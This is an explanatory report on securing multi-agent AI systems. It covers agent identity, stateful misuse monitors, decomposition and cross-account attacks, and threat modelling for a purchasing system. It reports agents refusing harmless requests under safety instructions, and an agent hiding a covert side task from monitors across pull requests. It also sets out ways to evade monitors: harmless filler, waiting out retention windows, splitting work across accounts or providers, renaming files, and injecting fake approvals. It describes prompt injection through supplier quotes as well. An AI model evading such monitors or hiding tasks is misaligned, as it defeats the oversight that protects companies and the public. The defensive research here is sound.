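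NIST's February 2026 concept paper on agent identity drew more than 600 responses, and on 27 October NIST released ten design tenets, Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports. Under these tenets, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST says that preventing a confused-deputy attack takes several controls together, and acknowledges that current standards do not fully meet every tenet. It still plans to publish a practice guide with example implementations. NCCoE, the NIST centre running the project, is accepting comments on a rolling basis through its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.

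Respondents to NIST disagree about whether agents need new identity standards or adaptations of existing ones. NIST's Ryan Galluzzo says in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* that more of them favour adaptation. Adaptation seems reasonable for signatures and permissions, which work much as they do for other software. It is less clear that existing standards can express what a person meant an agent to do.

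### Identity across organisations and privacy

Inside one company, the same administrators can issue credentials, revoke them and decide which agents may order payments. When the manufacturer uses an outside screening firm, it relies on the firm to protect its own keys and report compromised agents. The firm may also divide the work among agents that the manufacturer never sees. A valid signature would show that the firm sent the answer, but not that all its internal agents behaved properly.

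Booth and colleagues left external agents from untrusted sources out of the first phase of NIST's project. Consumers' agents are especially difficult. A shop has little control over a customer's agent, and NIST notes that it may not be able to tell the agent from the customer if the customer has shared a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, is in the early stages of exploring agent authenticators that would be tied to users. NIST has since decided to cover consumer uses in its project as well.

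SpruceID, an identity company, proposed to NIST that every working agent have an identifier tied to its organisation and a chain of delegation leading to a responsible legal person, so that someone is answerable for the agent's actions. When an agent uses an employee's account, the log may not show which of them acted. A separate identity for the agent would fix that, and the chain would show on whose behalf it acted.

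The same chain can reveal a lot about people. If every request to a supplier names the employee behind it, the supplier can learn who buys what for the manufacturer. A private person's agent might leave a similar record of medical appointments, travel and purchases. Biometric Update reports that Frances Zelazny of the identity company Prove argues for tying accounts to biometrics. That might make fraud harder, but people can't replace their faces or fingerprints if the data leaks.

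The IETF draft lets an agent disclose only selected fields of its card. The publisher signs a hash of each field, and the receiver checks that each disclosed field matches its hash. An agent could show that it works for the manufacturer without listing everything it can do. However, companies that compare their records can still track an agent that presents the same key or signature everywhere.

A "legal person" can be a company, so the chain shown to outsiders doesn't have to end with an individual. The manufacturer could sign requests in its own name and keep a private record of which employee made each one. Suppliers would see only the company, but auditors could check the record after a fraud.

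Limits on one owner's use of many agents are harder to reconcile with privacy, because the system has to know which agents have the same owner. A registrar could verify each owner and issue a different pseudonym for every system the owner joins. All of a fraudster's agents in one voting system would then share a pseudonym and one vote, but other systems could not use that pseudonym to track the agents. The registrar would still know who owned every agent, so a leak of its records would undo much of the privacy protection.

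## How can an attack spread over many messages or accounts be detected?

Signatures and permissions do not stop a harmful task if every step comes from a genuine sender who has the right to take it. A monitor may still notice the pattern, but only if it can compare each message with earlier ones. Security researchers call this kind of monitor stateful, because it keeps a record, or state, that changes with every message. If *x*ₜ is the message at time *t* and *h*ₜ is the state after it,

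*h*ₜ = *U*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ),

where *U* is the rule for updating the record. A stateful monitor judges *h*ₜ, while a stateless one judges *x*ₜ alone.

### What a detector has to remember

How much a detector has to remember depends on how widely the attacker has spread the attack, as the purchasing system illustrates.

| Scope | What the detector remembers | What it could catch | What it would still miss |
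|---|---|---|---|
| One message | Nothing else | A quote that contains a complete jailbreak text | An instruction split between two documents |
| One session | Earlier requests, answers and tool calls | A request for new bank details, then a higher limit, then a payment | The same steps on different days |
| All agents in a system | Messages, tool results and memory entries, with their authors | Harmless-looking notes from three agents that add up to a forbidden payment | Help that the attacker gets outside the system |
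| All sessions of an account | A summary or selection of past requests | One employee's four $9,000 orders for parts of a forbidden machine | The same orders from four employees |
| Linked accounts | Which accounts seem to belong together, and what each has asked for | Four employees who each order some of the parts | Accounts that nothing connects |

No single party can see all the messages and accounts an attack might use. The manufacturer can read everything its own agents write, whichever company supplies the models, but it can't see what a fraudster asks a chatbot at home. The chatbot's provider can compare its customers' accounts, but it may never learn what they did with the answers.

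Showing a monitor more of the history is not enough on its own. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites an experiment in which an agent spread a covert side task across several pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Monitors that were only given more of the history missed the task, and only a monitor that tracked the build-up of suspicious signs caught it.

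### One conversation

A decomposition attack is easiest to catch when it stays in one conversation, because the monitor can read all of it. In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025), Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed using small models to judge the conversation so far after each request. Even a monitor without a special design may do well. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), Brown, Bhargav and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini read conversations in which an attacker worked through a hacking task step by step. The model caught essentially all of these attacks at a modest false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags).

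Some defences also try to waste the attacker's time. *CoopGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes four LLM agents that protect a chatbot and share a record of its conversation with the user. A deferring agent estimates how suspicious the conversation is and gives vague answers to slow an attacker down. A tempting agent writes decoys that look helpful but are of no use to the attacker, and a forensic agent logs the attacker's methods. A system agent combines their output, chooses the response and updates the shared record. The tempting agent needs that record to keep its decoys consistent, because an attacker might notice a contradiction.

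The deferring agent's suspicion score at turn *t* is

*S*ₜ = σ(Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ *F*(*x*ₖ)), summed over *k* = 1, …, *t*.

*F*(*x*ₖ) measures how suspicious message *k* is, and σ converts the total to a fixed range. The decay factor λ makes older messages count for less. If λ were 0.8, a message from ten turns ago would count only 11% as much as the current one. An attacker could therefore lower the score by sending harmless messages for a while, although the forensic agent's log would still contain the earlier messages.

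The researchers tested CoopGuard on 5,200 prompts, built from 100 harmful questions, a rephrased version of each, and a set of jailbreak prompts. The table shows how often attacks over several turns succeeded.

| Protected model | With CoopGuard | With the best of five other defences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.0% | 6.8% |

The paper claims that CoopGuard reduces attack success by 78.9% compared with state-of-the-art defences, but this figure depends heavily on the weaker defences in the comparison. Against the best alternative, the reduction was 63% for GPT-5, but only 7% for Gemini and 12% for DeepSeek, both within the reported margins of error.

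These tests provide little evidence about attackers who adapt to CoopGuard. The 5,200 prompts become more evasive from turn to turn, but the researchers wrote them in advance, so the prompts could not change in response to a decoy. A separate test used PAIR, the automated jailbreak that rewrites its prompt after each failure. It succeeded in 5% to 16% of cases, depending on the model, but all three models tested were old. The experiments do not seem to include an attacker who knows about the decoys and tries to recognise them, for example by asking for a fact that is easy to check.

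In a longer paper, *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues report that their system detected 98% of attacks in a mixed set of harmful and harmless messages and wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless ones. It added 1.2 to 1.5 seconds to each turn and reduced the number of requests the system could handle by about 20%. They describe the delay as a deliberate burden on attackers, but it slows ordinary users too. A false alarm may also do more harm here than in a system that refuses, because the user may act on a convincing decoy instead of looking elsewhere.

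CoopGuard targets attackers who try a complete jailbreak in every turn, which the longer paper distinguishes from attacks that scatter a harmful goal across many harmless-looking turns. CoopGuard's results are therefore weak evidence about these decomposition attacks, even though it keeps a record of the conversation.

### Warnings between agents

In a multi-agent system, malicious text can move from agent to agent, and every agent that receives it can raise the alarm. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski et al., 2025) tested how well agents do this in a simulated chemistry laboratory with seven agents, including a manager, a safety consultant and a technician that operated a robot. Once the agents had begun their normal work, the experimenters sent one of them a message meant to make the laboratory mix chemicals that would explode. They never sent it directly to the manager, which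 had authority over the others, or to the technician, which would probably have obeyed without passing it on.

The agents mostly reworded the instruction as they spread it, unlike in Lee and Tiwari's experiments, where the text copied itself. In one run, the safety consultant told a colleague that a customer urgently needed the mixture. The colleague told the manager that it was redirecting all resources to the task, and the manager told the technician to get the robot ready and follow the safety protocols. By then the instruction looked like routine work, so a filter searching for the original wording would probably have missed it.

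Peigné and colleagues compared adding safety instructions to every agent's prompt with giving every agent a "vaccine", a false memory of having safely handled a different malicious request. The passive version of each defence encouraged agents to refuse, and the active version also encouraged them to warn the others. To test whether the defences made agents less cooperative, the researchers separately gave them unusual but harmless instructions and counted how often they complied.

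| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless instructions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

In 180 runs per defence across five models, the active vaccine reduced the number of explosions from 42 to 18, and active instructions reduced it to 22. That gap is too small to show that the vaccine works better. The defences differed much more clearly in their effect on cooperation. With passive instructions, agents accepted only about 60% as many harmless requests as before, while the vaccines barely reduced acceptance on average.

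The "security tax" in the paper's title is this loss of cooperation, which was largest in one version of GPT-4o. With active instructions, no attack on that model succeeded, but it accepted only 17% of the harmless requests, down from 92%. A purchasing system in that state might be safe mainly because its agents had stopped helping each other. Active instructions also did not reliably make systems safer. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, they raised the share of runs that ended in an explosion from 14% to 33%.

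The vaccine results suggest that the tax is avoidable, but the evidence is limited. The study tested models from 2024 or earlier in one laboratory, with one harmful goal and 12 malicious messages. Compliance with odd requests is also a rough measure of cooperation, since agents can follow every instruction and still work badly together.

### One account over many sessions

An AI provider can look for harmful patterns across all the sessions of one account. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*) introduces a benchmark for such defences. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing questions about hazardous subjects to make them more dangerous. They kept only those that several strong models answered in the same way, a Claude model refused, and weak models usually got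 wrong. These filters reduced 4,800 candidates to 50 biology questions, plus some on cybersecurity.

The researchers then split the questions into subquestions, which they labelled harmful, and used subquestions from the original, less dangerous questions as harmless examples. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random harmful item a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

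Llama Guard 3, a safety filter that judged each subquestion separately, scored 0.60. It reached 0.76 after training on examples of this attack. It did better on ordinary jailbreak prompts, scoring 0.71 before training and 0.89 after.

The simplest way to add memory is a rolling window of an account's most recent requests. This worked when about half of an attacker's requests were harmful, but an attacker could defeat it by sending enough harmless requests to push the harmful ones out. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore tried a buffer that holds the 30 most suspicious requests from an account's history, however old they are. A second model reads the buffer and decides whether to block the account. The AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard as the judge, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger Llama 3 70B.

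The buffer needs little storage and one extra model call per request, but it depends on the scores used to decide which requests to keep. An AUC of 0.76 means that a harmful subquestion scores below a harmless one 24% of the time. If an attacker hid a few harmful subquestions among 390 harmless ones of the same kind, about 94 of the harmless ones would outrank a typical harmful one, which would then miss the 30 places in the buffer. The most suspicious requests might still get in, and filler about cooking would be much easier to tell apart from harmful subquestions. But Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found that harmless filler could significantly raise the false-alarm rate of every detector they tried.

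### Linking accounts by their requests

The buffer relies on an attacker continuing to use one account. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested an attack in which an open model, gpt-oss-120b, directed GPT-5.2 agents under separate accounts. The open model described each piece of a hacking task to the agents as ordinary engineering work. It solved none of the hard security challenges alone, but 37% to 40% with the agents' help. The monitor that caught essentially every step-by-step attack in one conversation caught only about 20% of these distributed attacks.

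Their alternative monitor groups requests from all accounts by subject:

1. A small model reads each new request with its conversation and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Software converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The software compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of requests. The request joins the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
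4. If the request looks suspicious enough, or the highest scores in its cluster add up to more than a threshold, another model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse.

Comparing a request with a few cluster centres is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation. The slow last step also runs rarely, so about 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with an ordinary monitor.

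The researchers hid the attacks among harmless conversations from coding and web agents. The table compares their monitor with one that reads each conversation separately.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Separate conversations | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clusters | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Separate conversations | 55% | 1.47% |
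| 100 | Clusters | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Clustering helped in both settings, but not dramatically. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the clustering monitor wrongly refused 4.3% of harmless conversations when set to detect 85% of attacks, compared with 9% for the ordinary monitor. An attack counted as detected if the monitor refused at least one harmful request, but by then the attacker might already have what they needed, or might continue from another account.

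Unlike CoopGuard, this monitor was tested by people trying to beat it. Six testers attacked successive versions for two months, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that renaming files or changing the vocabulary could scatter one attack over several clusters, and that ambiguous requests stayed in the monitor's memory too long and caused false alarms. In response, the researchers changed the monitor to consider several related clusters for each request and remove duplicates.

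Some testers attacked the monitor's own model by writing fake approvals into their conversations, and the defence caught 528 of 644 such sessions (82%). It also caught many ordinary jailbreaks, because people who develop a jailbreak tend to try variants of it from several accounts. Catching these jailbreaks may be the monitor's most practical use, since repeated attempts are easier to connect than the parts of a carefully divided task.

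### Why most flagged accounts may be innocent

Attackers are probably much rarer in real traffic than in these tests. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are colluding on harmful tasks. Its detector has 99% sensitivity, so it flags 99% of colluding accounts, and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags 99 of the 100 colluding accounts, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 innocent accounts. The share of flagged accounts that are actually colluding is

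99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%.

If the provider banned every flagged account, it would ban 101 innocent customers for each colluding one. Having staff check each flagged account for ten minutes instead would take nearly 1,700 hours. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 for half the flags to be right.

Results from a balanced test can mislead when attacks are rare. In the mixed test of the CoopGuard system, 92% of flagged messages were attacks. If only one in every 10,000 messages were an attack, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 0.1% of flagged messages would be attacks.

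Combining evidence from several accounts can help a lot if the provider knows which accounts belong together. Suppose the 100 colluding accounts form ten groups of ten, and the provider investigates a group only if the detector flags at least three of its members. The provider would almost certainly find all ten colluding groups. If the other accounts also formed groups of ten and false alarms were independent, the provider would investigate only about 11 innocent groups. About half of the investigations would then involve colluding groups, with the same detector.

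False alarms within a group are unlikely to be independent, though. Thirty students on a computer security course may all ask about the same flaw in the same week, and a clustering monitor would group them because their requests are similar. The provider could tell them from an attacker if it knew they were taking a course, but it might not be able to learn this from their requests alone.

### Limits on linking accounts

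Requests from one attacker's separate accounts can look just like requests from strangers. Sun and colleagues prove that a monitor cannot tell the two cases apart if the data it receives is identical in both, even if the provider computes embeddings, suspicion scores or anything else from the requests. A better model can identify the purpose of each request more accurately, but it still has no information about who receives the answers.

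An account's past behaviour can sometimes help distinguish attackers from honest users. If honest users who need sensitive functions tend to return under the same accounts, the provider can restrict those functions for new accounts without affecting many of them. The restriction affects honest users as much as attackers when most of both groups are new. Even a useful restriction becomes less effective if attackers can keep retrying from free accounts.

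Sun and colleagues tested ten defences, allowing each to block at most 1% of harmless requests for the functions attackers needed and 0.5% of unrelated requests. Every defence either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits. This result applies to attackers who can keep their accounts from being linked, which takes effort and may fail. Reliable identity checks or a charge for each new account would make it harder to keep accounts separate, but would also burden people who can't pay or have good reasons to remain anonymous.

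### Privacy, retention and other providers

A provider can connect two requests only if it keeps some record of the earlier one until the later one arrives. If it deletes everything after 30 days, an attacker who waits 31 days between steps will never have two steps on record at once. Keeping records for years would prevent this, but it would also expose years of customers' conversations to data breaches, legal demands and snooping by employees.

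A provider can reduce the risk by storing only suspicion scores, or only the 30 requests in a buffer, instead of a full history. But an innocent person's 30 most suspicious requests might be about drugs, an illness or a violent partner, which may be the ones they would least want anyone to keep. Scores alone reveal much less, but neither a person nor a model can use them to check whether a flag was justified.

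Each provider receives only its own traffic, so an attacker who splits a task among three companies leaves a single harmless request in each company's logs. Keeping better records does not help a company detect the requests sent to the others. If the attacker runs part of the task on an open model on their own computer, no provider has a record of that part.

Providers could exchange scrambled versions of customers' phone numbers or payment details to find accounts that share them, but this would miss an attacker who uses different details for each account. They could also share the requests themselves and compare them by subject, as in the clustering monitor, but that would give customers' private conversations and trade secrets to competitors.

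The intended victim is sometimes better able to detect the attack. The manufacturer cannot see which chatbots helped four employees write their orders, but all four orders arrive in its purchasing system. It can add up the ordered parts that fit each machine, without reading anyone's conversations.

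## How should a threat model cover these attacks?

The manufacturer will add up its employees' orders only if someone has foreseen that several employees might split a forbidden purchase. People write threat models to foresee such attacks. A threat model describes what a system must protect, who might attack it, how they could succeed and what would stop them.

A threat model for a chatbot can start from a single hostile prompt. The tester asks whether any input *x* makes the model *f* produce something in the set of forbidden results *B*:

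*f*(*x*) ∈ *B*.

This assumes one attacker, who sends one input and gets one decision. In the purchasing system, the attacker may be four employees. The input may be three harmless-looking notes in different places, and the decision may be an approval, a saved note and a payment, made weeks apart by different agents. A tester could send hostile prompts to every agent, find that they all refuse, and still miss these attacks.

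Yang and colleagues therefore analyse a whole run of a system instead of a single message or agent. They argue that a threat model must state the attacker's position, what the attacker can control and for how long, and which property of which party the system should protect. Naming the party matters because the parties' interests can conflict. Letting every agent read every order might help the company catch fraud, but it would also expose what each employee buys.

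### A procedure for the purchasing system

The manufacturer could build a broader threat model in six steps:

1. List every agent and everyone on whose authority the system acts. Employees place orders, a manager signs large ones, and an administrator installs plugins. Suppliers and the outside screening firm have no authority over the system, but they belong on the list because their text enters it.
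2. Draw every path by which one party can affect another. Besides messages, this includes shared memory, files, tool results, repeated calls after an error, and the screens on which people approve actions.
3. Mark the trust boundaries, including those between the company's own agents.
4. State what identifies the sender on each path.
5. State what each agent can cause, directly or through others. The mail agent cannot send money, but it supplies the bank details that the payment agent uses.
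6. Ask what harm any one party could do, and then what any group could do together.

Before adding signatures, the company might find the following on some of its paths.

| Path | What identifies the sender | What a false message could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier to mail agent | An email address | A false quote or new bank details |
| Any agent to shared memory | Nothing | An approval that lasts until December |
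| Compliance agent to orchestrator | A name in the roster | Approval of a sham supplier |
| Orchestrator to payment agent | A place in the workflow | A payment |
| Any agent to the manager's approval screen | A name that the agent fills in itself | A manager's signature |

The approval screen is easy to overlook because the receiver is a person. Nguyen and colleagues describe dashboards that take an agent's name from such a field, so a compromised agent can give the manager advice under a trusted agent's name. They also describe screens that show each agent's actions separately but never the whole sequence, so the manager would approve an attack one harmless-looking piece at a time.

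Asking what groups could do is the hardest step. The purchasing system has ten parties if the company counts the five agents, an employee, the manager, the administrator, a supplier and the screening firm. They can form 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 different groups, too many to examine one by one. It is easier to start from a harm and work backwards. Let *R* be the set of conditions that the harm requires, *H* the conditions that honest parties supply in their ordinary work, and *S*ᵢ those that party *i* could supply if it were malicious or compromised. A group *C* can cause the harm if

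*R* ⊆ *H* ∪ ⋃ *S*ᵢ, with the union taken over every *i* in *C*.

Suppose a payment requires an employee's order, a quote with bank details and a signed approval from the compliance agent. An honest employee who needs helmets supplies the order, so *H* already contains it. A fraudster can supply the quote, and a compromised compliance agent can supply the approval. The attack therefore needs a group of two, unless instructions hidden in the quote can take over the compliance agent, in which case one fraudster is enough.

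The company could add a condition, such as a phone call from the manager to a number that did not come from the supplier. The fraudster would then have to deceive or recruit the manager as well. Adding a second compliance agent would help less if both ran on the same model and read the same documents, because they would probably miss the same sham suppliers. Yang and colleagues warn that agents can depend on each other in this way without colluding. It is safer for the threat model to count such agents as one party.

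Software may be able to do part of this work. *ATAG* (2025) proposes assessing multi-agent applications with attack graphs, which connect each step an attacker could take to the steps it makes possible. A graph can include only the paths that a person or program has found. The manufacturer could look for more in its own logs, such as places where its orchestrator repeated a call or accepted an answer without checking who had sent it. Bappy and colleagues built their threat model from recorded failures because, they argue, attacks constructed for a benchmark may not match what goes wrong in real deployments.

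A finished threat model can also go out of date while the system is running. An agent may start other agents, receive new permissions or save a note that remains after the agent stops. Yang and colleagues recommend tracking changes in membership, communication, stored information and authority, as well as describing the system's initial state. For example, if the orchestrator can create temporary agents, the company can't list them all in advance, so it would have to model the rule for creating them and decide which permissions they inherit.

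### Attackers in order of power

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes attackers along four dimensions: position, knowledge, goal and persistence. Position distinguishes outsiders who can only plant content, legitimate users, and people who can tamper with the models or tools the system depends on. Knowledge ranges from seeing only inputs and outputs, through knowing the architecture, to having full access. Microsoft's testers could often learn about a system's design by asking it, so the manufacturer should probably assume that attackers know the architecture.

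These dimensions do not include the number of attackers, which is the main concern in a divided task. Yang and colleagues treat the size of a coalition as a separate variable. Their four positions are an outsider, a user, a member of the system and someone who controls its infrastructure. For the purchasing system, it helps to split the users and the infrastructure further, which gives six attackers in rough order of power:

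1. Someone who can send one prompt, directly or in a document
2. A persistent user, who can try again and take small steps over weeks
3. Several coordinated users, or one person with several accounts
4. Someone who controls one agent
5. Someone who controls a channel between agents
6. Someone who controls the registry, the roster that determines which agents exist and which keys belong to them

The order is only approximate. Control of the compliance agent is more useful to an attacker than control of the research agent, and signatures prevent much of what an attacker could do with a channel. Attackers can also move up the list, for example by taking over an agent with a single prompt.

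Some evaluations leave out the strongest attackers. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark of privacy leaks, has three levels of attacker. The highest can control tools or agents' roles, but the benchmark excludes anyone with administrative access to the infrastructure. That is reasonable for a benchmark, since such an attacker could defeat almost any defence under test, but the manufacturer still has to decide who may edit its roster.

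The table applies all six attackers to the purchasing system. The controls are examples that a real company would need to check against its own design.

| Attacker | Entry point | Harm | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | Hidden instructions in a supplier's quote | The mail agent recommends a sham supplier | The mail agent can't approve suppliers or order payments | The compliance agent relies on a misleading summary |
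| Persistent user | An employee's account, used over several weeks | A new supplier, a higher limit and new bank details add up to a forbidden payment | The manager sees all recent changes for a supplier before the first payment | The steps are further apart than the record goes back |
| Coordinated users | Four employees' accounts | Four $9,000 orders supply a forbidden machine | Software adds up related parts across all accounts | Nobody recognises that the parts belong together |
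| Control of one agent | A quote that takes over the compliance agent | The sham supplier gets a validly signed approval | A person confirms new suppliers through an independent source | The fraudster has prepared that source too |
| Control of a channel | A relay between the orchestrator and the payment agent | The attacker changes bank details or resends an old order | The agents' software signs each message with a time and serial number | The attacker can still delay or block messages, including warnings |
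| Control of the registry | An administrator's account | An impostor gets the compliance agent's name and a valid key | Two administrators must approve each change | The two collude, or one attacker takes over both accounts |

A limit on payments would reduce the loss in several of these cases, whichever attacker caused it, but how much depends on the way the company sets the limit. If it paid each new supplier no more than $2,000 before the goods arrived, an attacker with 20 sham suppliers could still take $40,000. A combined limit of $10,000 on all such payments would cap the loss at that amount however many suppliers the attacker invented, although honest new suppliers might then have to wait for their money.

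The "control" column also needs more detail than a table can hold. Yang and colleagues ask five things about every defence: which attack path it should block, what it can observe, when it can intervene, what it has to trust, and what the system can recover if the defence fails. A signed approval, for example, blocks an impostor before the money leaves. It doesn't show why the compliance agent approved the supplier, and it depends on the registry of keys. If the registry is compromised, the company has to recheck every supplier approved since the attack began, including those whose approvals remain in shared memory.

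### How OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and MAESTRO treat the attacks

A company need not start from a blank page. Three widely cited resources cover agentic systems, but they do different jobs.

OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, published a top ten for agentic applications in December 2025. The list divides impersonation between two entries. In "identity and privilege abuse", agents reuse, escalate or leak inherited access, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. "Insecure inter-agent communication" covers unprotected messages that allow spoofing. OWASP's announcement cites a known exploit for several other entries, such as memory poisoning, but not for these two. Nguyen and colleagues give agent session smuggling as an example of insecure communication. In this attack, a rogue agent exploits trust in A2A to keep up a conversation over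 many turns.

The entry on cascading failures covers a compromised agent that affects others. None of the ten headings refers to a task divided between users or accounts. OWASP also has a separate guide to threat modelling for multi-agent systems. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) identifies several gaps in that guide, including unsafe escalation through delegation, covert coordination that emerges between agents, and backdoors involving more than one agent. The paper draws on what it calls anticipatory research, so some of these gaps concern attacks that may not have happened yet.

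MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Nguyen and colleagues report that its spring 2025 release added entries for impersonation and masquerading, which they interpret as covering agents that misrepresent who they are. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists further additions for agents that September, when the catalogue reached 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. Each entry describes one technique, so a defender has to combine several to model a joint attack. MITRE (2026) took a similar approach to attacks on OpenClaw, mapping them to ATLAS, drawing the sequence of steps, and looking for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers depend on.

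MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) is a threat-modelling method introduced in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025), published through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The user examines a system layer by layer, from the underlying model and its data up to the ecosystem of agents, and then looks for threats that cross layers. According to IriusRisk, a threat-modelling company, MAESTRO covers collusion and Sybil attacks, which older methods miss. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open review in June, expands the seven layers to ten and makes identity management one of the layers that run across the others.

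| Resource | What it provides | Impersonation | Joint attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic list | Ten risks | Divided between two entries | An entry on cascading failures, but no heading for divided tasks |
| MITRE ATLAS | A catalogue of techniques | Entries for impersonation and masquerading | The defender combines techniques into a sequence |
| MAESTRO | A method that works through layers | Identity management runs across the layers in version 2 | Includes collusion and Sybil attacks, according to IriusRisk |

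*Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which applied MAESTRO to a prototype network-monitoring agent, argues that older methods cannot follow a threat through an agent's memory, planning and tools. One of those methods is STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat, including spoofing and gaining privileges. Because spoofing is on the list, someone who applied STRIDE carefully to the path between the compliance agent and the orchestrator would ask about impersonation. They might be less likely to ask what three honest notes could cause together. *Securing Agentic AI* and *ATAG* also criticise OWASP's earlier list for LLM applications. Their criticism does not cover OWASP's agentic list, which came out months after both papers.

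The manufacturer might use MAESTRO to divide up its system, ATLAS to find techniques for each path, and OWASP's list to check for omissions. The manufacturer would still have to work out for itself which groups of employees and agents could cause a forbidden payment.

### Sixteen frameworks against 193 threats

Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security and governance frameworks against their list of 193 threats. A framework scored 1 for a threat if it gave minimal guidance, 2 if it covered the threat moderately or indirectly, and 3 if it offered a direct and specific mitigation. Scores of 2 or 3 counted as coverage. The table gives the results for the four frameworks with the most coverage.

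| Framework | Threats covered | Threats with a direct mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic list | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| US Defense Department toolkit for generative AI | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, by two authors at Amazon Web Services | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |

Identity and provenance accounted for 19 of the threats. OWASP had the highest average score on these, 2.16, just above "moderate, indirect". Another 34 threats involved exploiting trust between agents. ATLAS scored highest on those, at 2.09, but the average across all 16 frameworks was 1.37, the third-lowest of nine categories after unpredictable behaviour (1.23) and data leakage (1.34).

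According to the abstract, no framework covers a majority of the threats in any category, but these results contradict that. Uncovered threats score 1 and covered ones at most 3, so a framework that covers a share *p* of the threats in a category can average at most 1 + 2*p*. An average of 2.16 therefore requires *p* to be at least 58%. The abstract's claim may be a misstatement of the finding that no category's average across all the frameworks reached 1.6.

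The low averages also partly reflect the choice of frameworks. Several are general guidelines or policy documents, some written before multi-agent systems were common. A government ethics strategy, for example, would not be expected to explain how to authenticate messages between agents. MAESTRO does not appear to be among the 16, although a Cisco framework based on it is. The description of ATLAS predates the September 2025 additions, so its score may be too low.

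A coverage percentage also depends on how finely the researchers divide the threats. Their list has 34 trust threats and only seven kinds of injection, so trust counts almost five times as much towards the total, although Microsoft's testers consider injection the more reliable way to attack. One of the five threats that no framework covered is "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", which is hard to address specifically. A generative model proposed the threats, so covering more of them may not prevent more attacks. The comparison is useful for finding gaps in a framework, but it would be a poor reason to choose OWASP's list over one that scored three points lower.

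### Testing the whole system

A threat model makes predictions, for example that a compromised research agent cannot get money out of the company. The manufacturer can test this by giving that agent malicious instructions in a copy of the system and checking whether the simulated bank pays. The test should measure payments, disclosed data and saved notes, not just the final message to the employee.

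The attack success rate needs a precise definition. Suppose testers run the system 100 times with ten malicious messages in each run, and one message gets through in each of 20 runs. The success rate is 20% per run but 2% per message. Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations of multi-agent security and found that 13 calculated an attack success rate, but the meaning of the term varied with the attack. They recommend naming the unit, as in "per-run" or "per-message", and specifying what counts as success.

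A single success rate can also hide how close attacks came to succeeding, which recording the result at each stage would show. Suppose an attack on one design takes over the research agent in 60 of 100 runs, gets a false note into shared memory in 30, and obtains a payment in one. In another design, the attack takes over the agent in only one of 100 runs and obtains a payment in that run. Both designs have a 1% attack success rate, but the first depends heavily on its last control. Even full records of a run do not prove which step caused the harm, so Yang and colleagues suggest replaying the run without the suspected step.

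The testers should also compare the system with a single agent that has the same tools and receives the same attack. If that agent pays the fake supplier just as often, the company may need stronger injection defenses and tighter payment permissions more than it needs new rules for how its agents talk to each other. Yang and colleagues report that only six of the 21 evaluations where this comparison would have been informative included it.

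Experimenters can test for collusion by varying the number of malicious parties, *k*, and reporting the success rate for *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The rate at *k* = 0 is how often the system causes the same harm by accident. A sharp rise between two values may indicate a threshold. For example, classical methods for reaching agreement among *n* computers can tolerate *f* faulty ones only if *f* < *n*/3, so a group of seven can tolerate two but not three. These methods ensure that the honest members agree, but not that what they agree on is true.

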